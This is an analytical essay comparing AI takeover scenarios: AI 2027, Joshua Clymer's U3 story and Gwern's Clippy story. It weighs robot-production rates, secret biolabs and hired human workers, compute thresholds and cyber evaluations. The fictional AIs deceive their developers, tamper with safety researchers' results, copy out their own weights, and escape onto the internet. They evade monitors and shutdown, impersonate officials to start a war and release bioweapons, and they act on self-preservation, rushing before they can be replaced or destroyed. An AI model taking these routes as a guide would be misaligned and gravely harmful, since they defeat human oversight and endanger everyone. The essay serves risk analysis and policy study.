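AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The special economic zones, the robot economy and the new weapons do not exist yet. Two months earlier, AI was doing about a quarter of the remote-work jobs that had existed in 2024, and unemployment had risen by only about one percentage point in a year. So when humans lose that chance, AI is deeply integrated into one company, increasingly into the top of the US government and moderately into office work. It has made little difference yet to heavy industry, so robots can't have decided the outcome.

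*AI 2027* also says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that December, using the general disruption to create a pretext. It holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". They also have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, and might be able to stop it permanently. Agent-5 can also afford to wait, because starting to colonise space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach.

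These two claims are hard to reconcile. If people can switch Agent-5 off in December, they can presumably do it in January too, when it has no more robots than before, but they are less likely to try. The point of no return in AI 2027 is a forecast that nobody with the authority to shut Agent-5 down will want to, once senior officials depend on it and it controls the evidence about itself. That may well be right, but it is less final than a military defeat, because an engineer who found convincing proof of the deception in spring 2028 might still have persuaded somebody to cut the power.

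Each month of robot production makes such a discovery matter less. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs would overpower humanity if they turned on it, and people take comfort in the fact that they haven't. The robots therefore help the AI gain control by insuring it against the failure of its deception. It is hard to tell how much the AI needs this insurance, because *AI 2027* says so little about the coup the AI decided against, which could count as plausible with a 20% or a 90% chance of success.

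The robots are much closer to being necessary for exterminating humanity. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a misaligned superintelligence would want to automate quickly so that it could kill all humans "without the lights going out". The robots also give Consensus-1 its motive, since it turns on people when its factories run out of space. If the factories had grown more slowly, the conflict over land might have come decades later.

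### How fast robots could multiply

An appendix to *AI 2027* defends the pace of the build-up. It begins with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Alexander's favourite example is Willow Run, a bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, the plant was producing a bomber an hour.

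In the scenario, superintelligences similarly convert existing factories to make robots, use the robots to build better factories, and continue until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own mines and power supply. AI 2027 assumes that this conversion goes about five times as fast as the wartime one, but describes the estimate as very uncertain. Alexander is sceptical of such rapid automation, though he says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

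AI 2027 gives several reference points for how quickly a robot economy could double in size. The modern human economy takes about 20 years to double. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes around 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The factory itself probably weighs well under a million tons, judging by its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. AI 2027 speculates that a robot economy might one day resemble an alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

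For its story, AI 2027 uses a doubling time much closer to the car factory's. The zones would double in about a year if they were cut off from the rest of the world, and they double somewhat faster because they can buy supplies from the human economy and cannibalise its equipment. AI 2027 summarises this as growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

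The exact figure matters a good deal. Suppose the zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output doubles every *T* months. The number of robots they add in the 18 months before the attack is

$$\frac{T}{\ln 2}\left(2^{18/T}-1\right)\ \text{million.}$$

| Output doubles every | Monthly output after 18 months | Robots added | People per added robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2.8 million | about 32 million | 250 |
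| 7.5 months | 5.3 million | about 46 million | 170 |
| 3 months | 64 million | about 270 million | 30 |

With 8 billion people in the world, robots are heavily outnumbered in every row. They can work around the clock, though, which gives each one more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. If they were as capable as people, 32 million of them could do the work of about 140 million, somewhat fewer than the American labour force. This is a large industrial workforce but a small replacement for humanity, so on the slower assumptions Consensus-1 would need its robots and factories to be far more productive than ours. (The superintelligences in the story presumably design them that way.)

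### Testing the growth rate

The comparison with a car factory is incomplete because the factory doesn't make its own steel, presses or electricity. Doubling an economy requires doubling the steel mills and power stations too.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a fuller account of industrial growth in three stages. The doubling times in *AI 2027* broadly match this account. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories copy themselves about once a year with current technology. In the last stage, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. *AI 2027* reaches a million robots a month mostly by the first method, with AI telling people in the zones what to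 do.

Some readers of Forethought's article argued that its minimum doubling time was too short, because a solar-powered factory needs so much energy. Another reader thought a faster method was possible. Fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, so an AI might breed enormous numbers of similar creatures and have them merge into large biological robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) fills the gap in the car-factory argument with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. He finds that it could double roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods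 and no new technology. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

The doubling time stays short when Binder makes his assumptions less favourable. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer series behind his article, making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises it to just over two years if factories run at their current rate. Mining poorer ores barely changes it. Slow construction could matter more, because capital tied up for two years in a half-built factory could otherwise have more than doubled. But Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. An economy that consumed half its output and reinvested the rest would double every 20 months.

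These figures apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

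So the yearly doubling in *AI 2027* is reasonable, but the start is very fast. Its zones go from nothing to a rate of 12 million robots a year within 2028. Binder's estimates don't refute this, because he assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, without superintelligence or new inventions. They do show how much of the story's speed comes from superintelligent management, which is the part Alexander finds hard to believe.

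The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or about 45,000 a month. The story's monthly figure is 22 times that. Most of today's industrial robots are also arms that repeat programmed movements, while the zones would need robots that can do varied work.

In other ways a million robots a month is less extravagant than it sounds. At about 70 kilograms each, they would weigh 70,000 tons, a little over half the weight of the cars Tesla's Shanghai factory produces in a month. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000, a year's output would cost $360 billion. Companies in the scenario already spend $400 billion a year on data centres before the robot build-up starts. It would probably be harder to make enough motors, sensors and hands, which suppliers have never had to produce on this scale, and to give the robots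 the skill to use them in a messy factory.

Chips could be another limit. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chip production is so complex, and its lead times so long, that it might not double every year no matter how much money is spent. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so it could make up for delays by building more plants at once, though he said he hadn't looked at the industry in detail. Another commenter asked who would want all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The usual answer is that an arms race creates unlimited demand, and an arms race is how the zones begin in *AI 2027*.

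If the robot build-up took six years instead of two, the story might end the same way, since Agent-5 can wait. But Agent-5 would have to keep up the deception for three times as long, with millions of people working in its factories and a rival power watching. A slower build-up is a problem for the story mainly because it gives people more time to discover the deception.

### What the authors have changed since

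In a July 2025 note on *AI 2027*, the team moved its median date for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the dates earlier. His milestone is now an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

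One reason was that the length of programming tasks AI can complete had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as he had previously estimated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must be able to handle, from three years of human work to one.

Kokotajlo also says that events have been moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If the whole timeline is stretched at that rate from April 2025, the last month of human control falls in about May 2029 and the attack in 2033. But the factories need not be delayed by the same proportion as the software. If AI research speeds up and construction doesn't, superintelligence would arrive in a world with even fewer robots than in the scenario.

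The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend the decade solving alignment and keeping the transition reversible.

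The governments in the plan also negotiate severe limits on robot production. These limits make sense if the robots in *AI 2027* are insurance for the AI, because people can more easily switch off an untrustworthy AI if it has fewer robots. But the limits are severe only by the team's standards. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The team evidently accepts an economy almost as automated as the one in the race ending, as long as people find out whether the AI is trustworthy before they depend on it.

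Binder doubts that anyone could stop such a build-up for long. An automated economy could start almost anywhere, so even if the United States and China abstained, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the robots and the AI to run them. Plan A requires less than that. An economy that doubles every 16 months is already growing nearly as fast as Binder thinks possible with existing technology, so a country that cheated on robots alone would gain little at first. A country would be much more tempted to cheat on AI research and use the results to design better factories.

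## Clymer's story: hidden laboratories, hired workers and a war between states

Limits on robot production, like those in Plan A, would barely slow down U3, the AI in Joshua Clymer's story. In August 2026, around the time U3 brings down civilisation, people outnumber robots by a million to one, so the world has about 8,000 robots. The factories in *AI 2027* make that many every six hours by the end of 2028. U3 uses people instead of robots. It hires them before the collapse and recruits them afterwards, and almost none of those it hires know whom they are working for.

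### What U3 acquires

U3 starts with the data centres of its maker, the fictional company OpenEye, which has given it deep access for ordinary reasons. By October 2025 U3 writes almost all of the company's code, and employees soon look at no more than about 1% of its experiments. It also watches for intruders. In March 2026 it uses this security role to take control of OpenEye's machines and of the results that safety researchers see. Cleaning up would take nearly six months of human work. Clymer supposes that OpenEye probably wouldn't accept the delay even if it found out, because its closest competitors are only four to seven months behind.

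Foreign intelligence services then help U3 spread. Israel has already stolen OpenEye's earlier models, but U3 has kept itself out of reach. It now lets an Israeli informant inside the company take a compressed copy of its model. Within months, copies are running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia, and one has escaped from a Russian test server onto the internet.

The copies on the internet take remote jobs, trade on financial markets and run scams. They spend the proceeds on computing until they have the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, around the world. At two dollars an hour per chip, a common rental price in 2025, that would cost about $15 million a month. U3 keeps these clusters small to avoid attention and does most of its demanding thinking in OpenEye's data centres, which OpenEye pays for.

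U3's earnings also pay for several biotechnology companies, the story's main example of secret build-up. Their chief executive is an AI that appears on video calls, and in early 2026 few people would guess that it isn't human. The companies open high-containment laboratories in poorly regulated countries. In Moscow, workers in their twenties wear headsets that record everything they see, and they receive instructions in Russian through earbuds. They think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but after about four months they have made a biological weapon.

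Meanwhile U3 plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing until each government expects the other to attack. In July 2026 it imitates a commander's voice in a call to an American warship near Taiwan, gives the right authentication codes and orders a strike on China. The president is also surprised but backs the attack, and Congress authorises the war. Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials are too suspicious of how the fighting began to escalate that far.

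U3 then releases its pathogens. As the economy stops, work starts at hidden bases on every major continent, which U3 has stocked with batteries, AI chips, excavators, manufacturing machines and weapons. U3 has also picked out easily manipulated criminal groups and cult leaders and vaccinated them or sent them protective suits. They come to the bases and make radios, cameras, vaccines and more suits under constant surveillance. Russia surrenders in return for vaccines and resistant crops, while the United States and China keep fighting and lose.

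By January 2027 only 3% of humanity, about 250 million people, is still alive. U3's soldiers drive through empty towns and collect starving survivors in trucks. By 2029 U3 is building nuclear power plants, and by 2031 robots outnumber human labourers. U3 no longer needs people, but it keeps the survivors alive under glass domes because it retains a trace of its original morality and doing so takes few resources.

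### Why U3 does not wait

U3 would need much less violence if it waited for armies and companies to adopt it. In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Clymer gave two reasons why it hurries instead. With each day that passes, OpenEye becomes more likely to discover that U3 is misaligned and try to replace it. Other developers will have competitive AIs within a few months, some of which may be loyal to their makers.

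Loyal AIs already cause U3 trouble in the story. One of them, Claudius, publicly accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the warning because the companies trailing OpenEye have an obvious interest in slowing it down. U3 breaks into some data centres and replaces its rivals with imitations that share its goals, but other data centres are too well defended to attack.

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* can wait for years because its one serious rival is also misaligned and willing to bargain. The amount of integration in these two stories therefore depends partly on how secure the AI's lead is. An AI with no aligned rivals has time to let people build it a robot economy, while one with a lead of a few months has to rely on roughly what already exists.

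In Clymer's story, the United States and China agree not to deploy AI much more capable than Nova, OpenEye's consumer product, except for military purposes and some small-scale research. The agreement would also have kept U3 from taking over the economy until the two governments changed their minds. But it does not stop an AI already loose inside a research company, and it closes off one of the slower, less violent routes to power.

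Humans have soldiers, aircraft and satellites, while U3 has almost nothing. U3 could build up its own forces to match them, but it is quicker to weaken humanity to its own level. Clymer calls the weapon an "equalizer". After the collapse, U3 has to rebuild faster than the survivors, which he compares to an expert at the computer game StarCraft playing a beginner. Even if the attack worked as planned, which many would doubt, U3 would have destroyed most of the economy that supplied its hardware. But its first industrial base can be tiny by the standards of *AI 2027*, because it is competing with a ruined world.

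### What the story does without and what it uses

Robots are so rare in Clymer's story that they play no part in the attack. U3 commands no army when the war starts. It forges a single order and leaves the rest to people. AI has not reorganised heavy industry either, and the factories that make U3's laboratory equipment presumably work much as they did in 2024.

Office work has changed far more. By late 2025, OpenEye's public model can replace about 20% of knowledge workers, and Nova can replace nearly all of them at a hundredth of the cost. Large technology companies let AI agents start businesses that one or two employees loosely oversee. U3 benefits from all these changes, but it would help to know which ones it needs.

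Clymer's story depends heavily on two conditions that existed before anyone built a capable AI. The more important one is remote work. U3 can earn wages, sign contracts and run a company only because people are used to dealing with employees and executives they never meet. The other, almost as important, is that laboratory equipment can be bought. Otherwise, U3 would have to take over a laboratory whose scientists already knew what their instruments were for. Clymer said in the interview that safeguards in this area are patchy because some countries and companies are poorly regulated.

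The other two conditions seem helpful to U3 but not essential. People in the story are used to taking orders from AI, so nobody finds the earbuds strange. If they weren't, U3 could hire human laboratory managers, though more people would then understand the whole project. States that steal AI models give U3 a way out of OpenEye and a place to run, and they have their own reasons for secrecy. But an AI that already controlled its maker's machines might well have found another way out.

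Throughout the story, U3 uses people to do work that robots would otherwise do. Before the collapse, it pays technicians to move samples between machines that it can't operate itself. Afterwards, recruits assemble equipment because U3 has the vaccines and will kill anyone who rebels. *AI 2027* also uses human workers to build its first robot factories, but they know that an AI is in charge and their government approves. In Clymer's story, U3 depends on human labour for about five years, until 2031. It kills most of the people who could have worked for it and then relies on the survivors, and it is far from clear that so few people could keep its computers running.

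### AI systems that hire people

Since Clymer wrote the story, AI systems have begun to hire people openly. One company that lets them is Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up whose co-founder, Lukas Petersson, interviewed Clymer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon's experiments grew within a year from a vending machine to shops and cafés. When a café needed a barista, the AI in charge advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Swedish labour inspectors examined one of the cafés and passed it.

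The AI managers are not very good yet. In a test Lichtenberg describes, about 25 Fortune journalists swamped an AI manager with requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and bought everything the night before the event. In August 2026 Luna, the AI that runs Andon's San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had written the attendance policy, forgotten it and needed a reminder to look it up. An employee quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity" and the job the easiest he had ever had.

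Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so its lapses are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would perform. The workers' behaviour is more informative. Applicants accepted jobs from an AI and turned up for work, though not always on time. But Luna's staff are legally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, and the arrangement is public. U3 also has to provide the legal employer and hide that it is an AI.

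The website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, comes closer to concealed employment. It lets AI agents advertise jobs to people and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 advertisements visible on one day that month. About a third were posted through software channels meant for automated use, although a person may have been behind some of them. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, including all those that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them. One automated system posted seven jobs that involved phoning a public library and returning the answers in a machine-readable format. Another account, apparently an AI agent's, advertised for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

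The market had far more applicants than completed jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that employers had filled fewer than 3% of some 12,000 places, and 35 of the 37 jobs marked as complete had no worker recorded. One of the two researchers did a small task as part of an application and heard nothing more. Some jobs do get done, though. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid a person to bring more beer when it was running low. RentAHuman has since moved on to larger experiments, including an AI-managed laundromat, according to its company profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

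*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that an AI that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. This is true for single tasks, but a laboratory needs the same people to come back every day for months and notice when something goes wrong. They would also have time to wonder what they are making.

An AI employer needs a bank account too. In tests from 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that models could rent computing power and handle cryptocurrency but failed completely at the identity checks that banks require. It concluded that they would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without human helpers. Models have improved greatly since then, but the checks require a legal identity, which an AI doesn't have. U3's real directors could help with this, but they would also have legal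 duties and a reason to ask where the money came from.

### AI that directs laboratory work

Clymer's technicians need little training because U3 watches them work and tells them what to do next. The best evidence against this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of complex biological procedures. Of those who could use leading chatbots as well as the internet, 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was far from statistically significant, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

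In that trial, novices had to work out for themselves what to ask. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by a Harvard team, whose approach is much more like U3's. It follows a user's work through mixed-reality goggles, recognises which step they have reached and corrects mistakes as they happen. The team tested it in a cleanroom, where researchers make microscopic devices. Novices who had only the manual often failed to complete an etching procedure, while novices with the goggles did as well as a typical experienced user. Novices with the goggles also got the thickness right at the first attempt when they coated a wafer with a thin film.

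Like U3, Lin and colleagues used people because robots still can't do long, delicate cleanroom work. But their system learned from recordings of experts doing the same procedures, so it passes on skills that people already have. U3 has to guide beginners through work that nobody has ever done, and must work out for itself what a correct result would look like. The Harvard system also helped develop a new process for making soft brain probes, which suggests that AI guidance can go beyond the recordings, at least with skilled researchers.

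Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a similar system, LabOS, which combines goggles with a robotic arm for tedious jobs such as mixing. Most scientists don't work like this yet. Most of the 12 interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) used AI only occasionally, at a computer, for tasks such as planning and writing up. One neuroscientist used it mainly to analyse data, in an office next door to the laboratory. A company whose staff took every instruction from an AI would still stand out in 2026, more than it does in Clymer's version of that year. But it could pass for an ambitious start-up, which is what U3's employees believe they have joined.

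### Could the laboratories and bases stay secret?

A reader of Clymer's story objected that people could not make a biological weapon without knowing it. History partly supports Clymer, since most workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee didn't know during the Second World War that they were enriching uranium for a bomb. But senior scientists did know, and the US government guarded the site and punished leaks. U3 has no such authority. In the story, its employees find a laboratory animal that has died horribly overnight and assume that an experiment has gone wrong. Nobody resigns and phones a journalist, although one person at any of the several laboratories could raise the alarm that way.

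Laboratory technicians can believe they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but whoever delivers military equipment to a base full of excavators and AI chips would need a different cover story, and Clymer doesn't supply one. The canopies don't hide the bases very well either. After the release, military analysts search satellite images and find suspicious camps that have appeared over the previous months, which they could have found earlier if they had thought to look. By the time they find the camps, U3 has added decoys and its enemies are short of missiles, so the bases need to stay hidden only until the attack.

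In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Clymer suggested that governments could look for such an AI by tracking shipments of important equipment and spying on biotechnology start-ups to find any that a misaligned AI might control. He preferred espionage to regulation, which is slow and which some governments do badly. Some AIs in his story would be well suited to this work, since Claudius already suspects U3, but nobody assigns them to it. A few competent searchers might have stopped the secret build-up before summer.

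### Four months of experiments

The story mistakenly dates U3's release of its pathogens to "June 2026", two weeks after the war starts in July 2026. Late July or August would fit everything else, since the laboratory work takes four months from March and the survivors later remember the days before September as the last of the old world. The real summer of 2026 passed without any of this, so the order and length of the steps matter more than the dates.

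The timing is very tight even with the slip corrected. The laboratories begin work soon after U3 takes over the data centres in March, funded by trading and remote jobs. But the copies that earn this money have only just escaped, and take a few months to build up their computing clusters. The bases also have to be built on several continents at about the same time. An extra six months would make this easier to believe, but OpenEye's nearest rivals are only four months behind.

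The biological work may take more than six extra months. Clymer had heard some biological risk researchers say that the US government could perhaps develop such a weapon in three years if it wanted to, while other scientists had said it was at least a decade away. U3 takes four months. It thinks far faster than any human, but an experiment that takes a human team a week also takes U3 a week. It can run thousands of tests at once, but that helps only when the tests don't depend on each other's results. Four months is enough time for about 17 week-long experiments in a row.

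Clymer calls these delays U3's biggest bottleneck and has it run many of its tests in simulation. When Petersson compared this to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, Clymer pointed out that AlphaFold relied heavily on existing data. U3 would have too little data for its purposes, so it would have to build accurate simulations almost from scratch. He described this part as speculative. The story avoids the need for robots by assuming extremely fast science. If the simulations were only moderately useful and the work took 18 months, U3 would lose its lead before it had a weapon, and it might then have to bargain with its rivals or seek power through armies and companies instead.

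Clymer is more confident than his disclaimers suggest. A few days after publishing the story, he told Petersson that he saw about a 40% chance of an AI takeover and about a 30% chance of broadly human-competitive AI within a year. If both happened, he said, he imagined events unfolding roughly as they do in the story. While writing it, he had also decided to buy a shelter against biological attack, and he was trying to work out how to afford one for his family.

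Clymer was much less attached to the weapon. Petersson suggested that there might be only a 5% chance an AI would use this one, but that there were probably many other 5% possibilities, which would add up. Clymer answered that he didn't know whether a superintelligence would build this kind of weapon and that it was "just an example". The possibilities add up to less if they share requirements. Many of the alternatives would also need a secret laboratory and results within months, so a government that learned to spot suspicious biotechnology companies could block many of them at once.

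## Gwern's Clippy: stolen money, hijacked computers and no permission

Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story, has no employer, customers or robots, and it takes almost everything it uses without permission. It never founds a biotechnology company, so monitoring such companies wouldn't help against it. Clippy starts as an overnight experiment at a fictional technology company, MoogleBook, and wipes out humanity about a month later. Gwern labels the parts of the story with lengths of time, from one second to one century, but most of the plot happens in the first week.

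### The first day

A MoogleBook researcher has to add error bars to a paper, so he starts another run of HQU, a program that evolves learning algorithms by testing them on a wide variety of games and tasks, and then goes out drinking. The run is small enough that he doesn't have to tell anyone. An international agreement, the Taipei Entente, requires companies to report training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days of computing. A run that size needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, which would make him miss his deadline.

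HQU learns that the most general way to solve a problem is to seize control of the environment. At about three in the morning, after some lucky improvements, it begins to understand itself as an agent in a world. This appears as a small bump on the researcher's graphs, which nobody is watching. HQU then finds an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people and make paperclips. Learning to predict text has made HQU good at playing characters, and Clippy's situation looks a lot like its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at only 0.001%. But it works out that an AI would get an enormous reward if it controlled its own score and nobody could ever interrupt it, so even a tiny chance of being Clippy changes its choices. HQU then takes each Clippy-like choice as further evidence that it is Clippy.

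MoogleBook has given HQU live internet access, because it wants to sell agents that can use any website. This is the only important access that anyone grants it. HQU finds a badly written site, breaks into the server behind it and copies itself there. The copy takes up 50 terabytes, which is too little to set off MoogleBook's alarms. (Sending that much at 10 gigabits per second takes about 11 hours, so the neglected website must have a remarkably good connection.)

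### Why Clippy does not look for work

Clippy, as Gwern now calls it, moves fast because it fears somebody has noticed its escape. It imagines careful logs and a hunt already under way, but the researcher is asleep and there is no auditor. Gwern calls this an understandable mistake and the biggest Clippy will ever make.

Two days later Clippy considers earning money legitimately, by trading shares or setting itself up as an outsourcing company. It decides against this because working with humans, which it compares to upgrading a horse with wheels, would take too long. Delay also reduces its reward, but its main concern is still that somebody will destroy it.

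By the end of that day, Clippy has copies on so many machines that no single attack could destroy it, so its original reason for hurrying is gone. But by then it has robbed a market full of alarmed traders and released a worm that security researchers are starting to study, so people really are about to come after it. The very low level of integration in Gwern's story is therefore due in large part to a belief that was false when Clippy first acted on it.

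### One week

On Friday, Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars, creates coins for itself and sells them. Traders work out what happened by Saturday, but Clippy has already moved the money. It buys all the cloud computing it can get through resellers and human intermediaries, using stolen identities and, if a salesperson wants a video call, a synthetic face.

On Sunday Clippy is spending $50 million an hour. At two dollars an hour per chip, that is enough to rent 25 million H100s, or 2,500 times as many as U3's scattered copies rent in Clymer's story. Even at a third of their rated speed, these chips would pass the Taipei reporting limit in about nine minutes. Computing may be cheaper in Gwern's unspecified future year, but a customer in 2026 would be very unlikely to find 25 million spare chips over a weekend.

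Clippy uses the rented computers to look for a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers and many household devices. It finds one and takes over about a billion machines. The money is running out by then, so it steals another half a billion dollars.

On Monday some of Clippy's copies start discrediting the researchers who are studying the worm. Others send people personalised propaganda or impersonate presidents to their associates. One system, LevAIthan, notices. It is a huge AI at a national laboratory, made up of many weaker models that may communicate only in text people can read, with humans in the chain to prevent secret messages. This makes it trustworthy but slow. After most of a day it tells its managers to press the shutdown button. They don't have the authority, so they run it again to check. Before they finish, Clippy sends hacked drones and bomb threats, and the laboratory's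 failsafes permanently cut its power and connections.

On Tuesday Clippy breaks into a secret supercomputer built to stay just below the reporting limit, and most of the hijacked machines begin training a successor. On Wednesday a few people realise how much computing power the worm controls. On Thursday network operators carry out old plans to shut down large parts of the internet, but the successor, Clippy2, finishes training the same day. By Friday there are a thousand copies of Clippy2, which matches the best humans at almost everything and beats them at most things.

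The story's "1 Month" section is very short. Nanomachines have killed people, and Gwern hints at nuclear war. At the end the remaining missiles launch. They are apparently aimed at space, because Clippy can't be completely sure that no aliens exist.

### What Clippy uses instead of integration

Clippy depends on how thoroughly people have connected everything to the internet, and its methods would work even if no bank, factory or ministry in the story relied on AI. Computing companies sell enormous amounts of processing to customers they have never met, and check identities remotely. A billion machines share a flaw, and hardly anyone looks after them. Drones, including some military ones, take instructions from online services. Clippy gets into the secret supercomputer through the suppliers of an air-conditioning repairman and a dairy-herd service.

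Most of this was already true when Gwern wrote the story in 2022, so slow adoption of AI would give little protection against a takeover like Clippy's. But governments could make such a takeover harder without restricting AI, for example by requiring manufacturers to keep household devices up to date.

Reliance on the internet also makes people reluctant to shut it down, as automation does in Christiano's stories. When the internet goes down in Gwern's story, companies that obey the rules stop working, which causes an instant recession. Traders and gamers try to get around the blocks, and some governments treat the shutdown as an act of war. Clippy keeps running over satellites and smaller networks.

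A reader of Gwern's story on the forum LessWrong thought a shutdown would work better than it does in the story, because operators could turn off the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes. Gwern replied that Russia had spent about a decade preparing to isolate its own network, with limited success, and that Ukraine was flying drones over Starlink, a satellite internet service. The reader answered that Russia didn't control the Ukrainian cities where the data centres were, and wasn't trying as hard as a government would in an apocalypse. Iran, which controls its own networks, cut off nearly all of its international internet traffic for about a week in 2019, so a determined government can do this at least within its own borders. But a shutdown separates the copies of Clippy without deleting them, and in the story it comes a few hours too late to stop them training a successor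 together.

Gwern doesn't say when humans lose their last chance to stop Clippy. It could be as early as Sunday, if a billion hijacked computers are enough to win, or weeks later, if Clippy still needs laboratories and factories.

### The run that nobody had to report

A petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the Taipei limit works out as

$$50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

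This is stricter than the real thresholds. The European Union's AI Act has special requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), and an American export framework, since withdrawn, used 10<sup>26</sup>. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10<sup>26</sup>. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest ones may have used more, and suggested 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> as a possible figure for one of them.

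HQU therefore becomes dangerous with less than a twentieth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That would be surprising today, but perhaps not for long. If algorithms became five times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would fit under the Taipei limit in two years.

Gwern also jokes that the limit counts only the final run, not the labelled data and earlier models that went into it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* similarly complains that real rules often ignore the computing used for synthetic data or for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models,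 outside regulation. That supports Gwern's point about thresholds, but not his account of an escape. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>, still more than double the Taipei limit.

The same figures raise a problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments publish advances in algorithms because they can monitor every computing cluster large enough to misuse them. backslashN worried that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He thought training a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even with recent improvements.

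### Breaking into computers

AI systems can now do much of the hacking in the story's first few days, at least under favourable conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the network's research section without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, one hour of Clippy's spending would pay for about 300,000 attempts.

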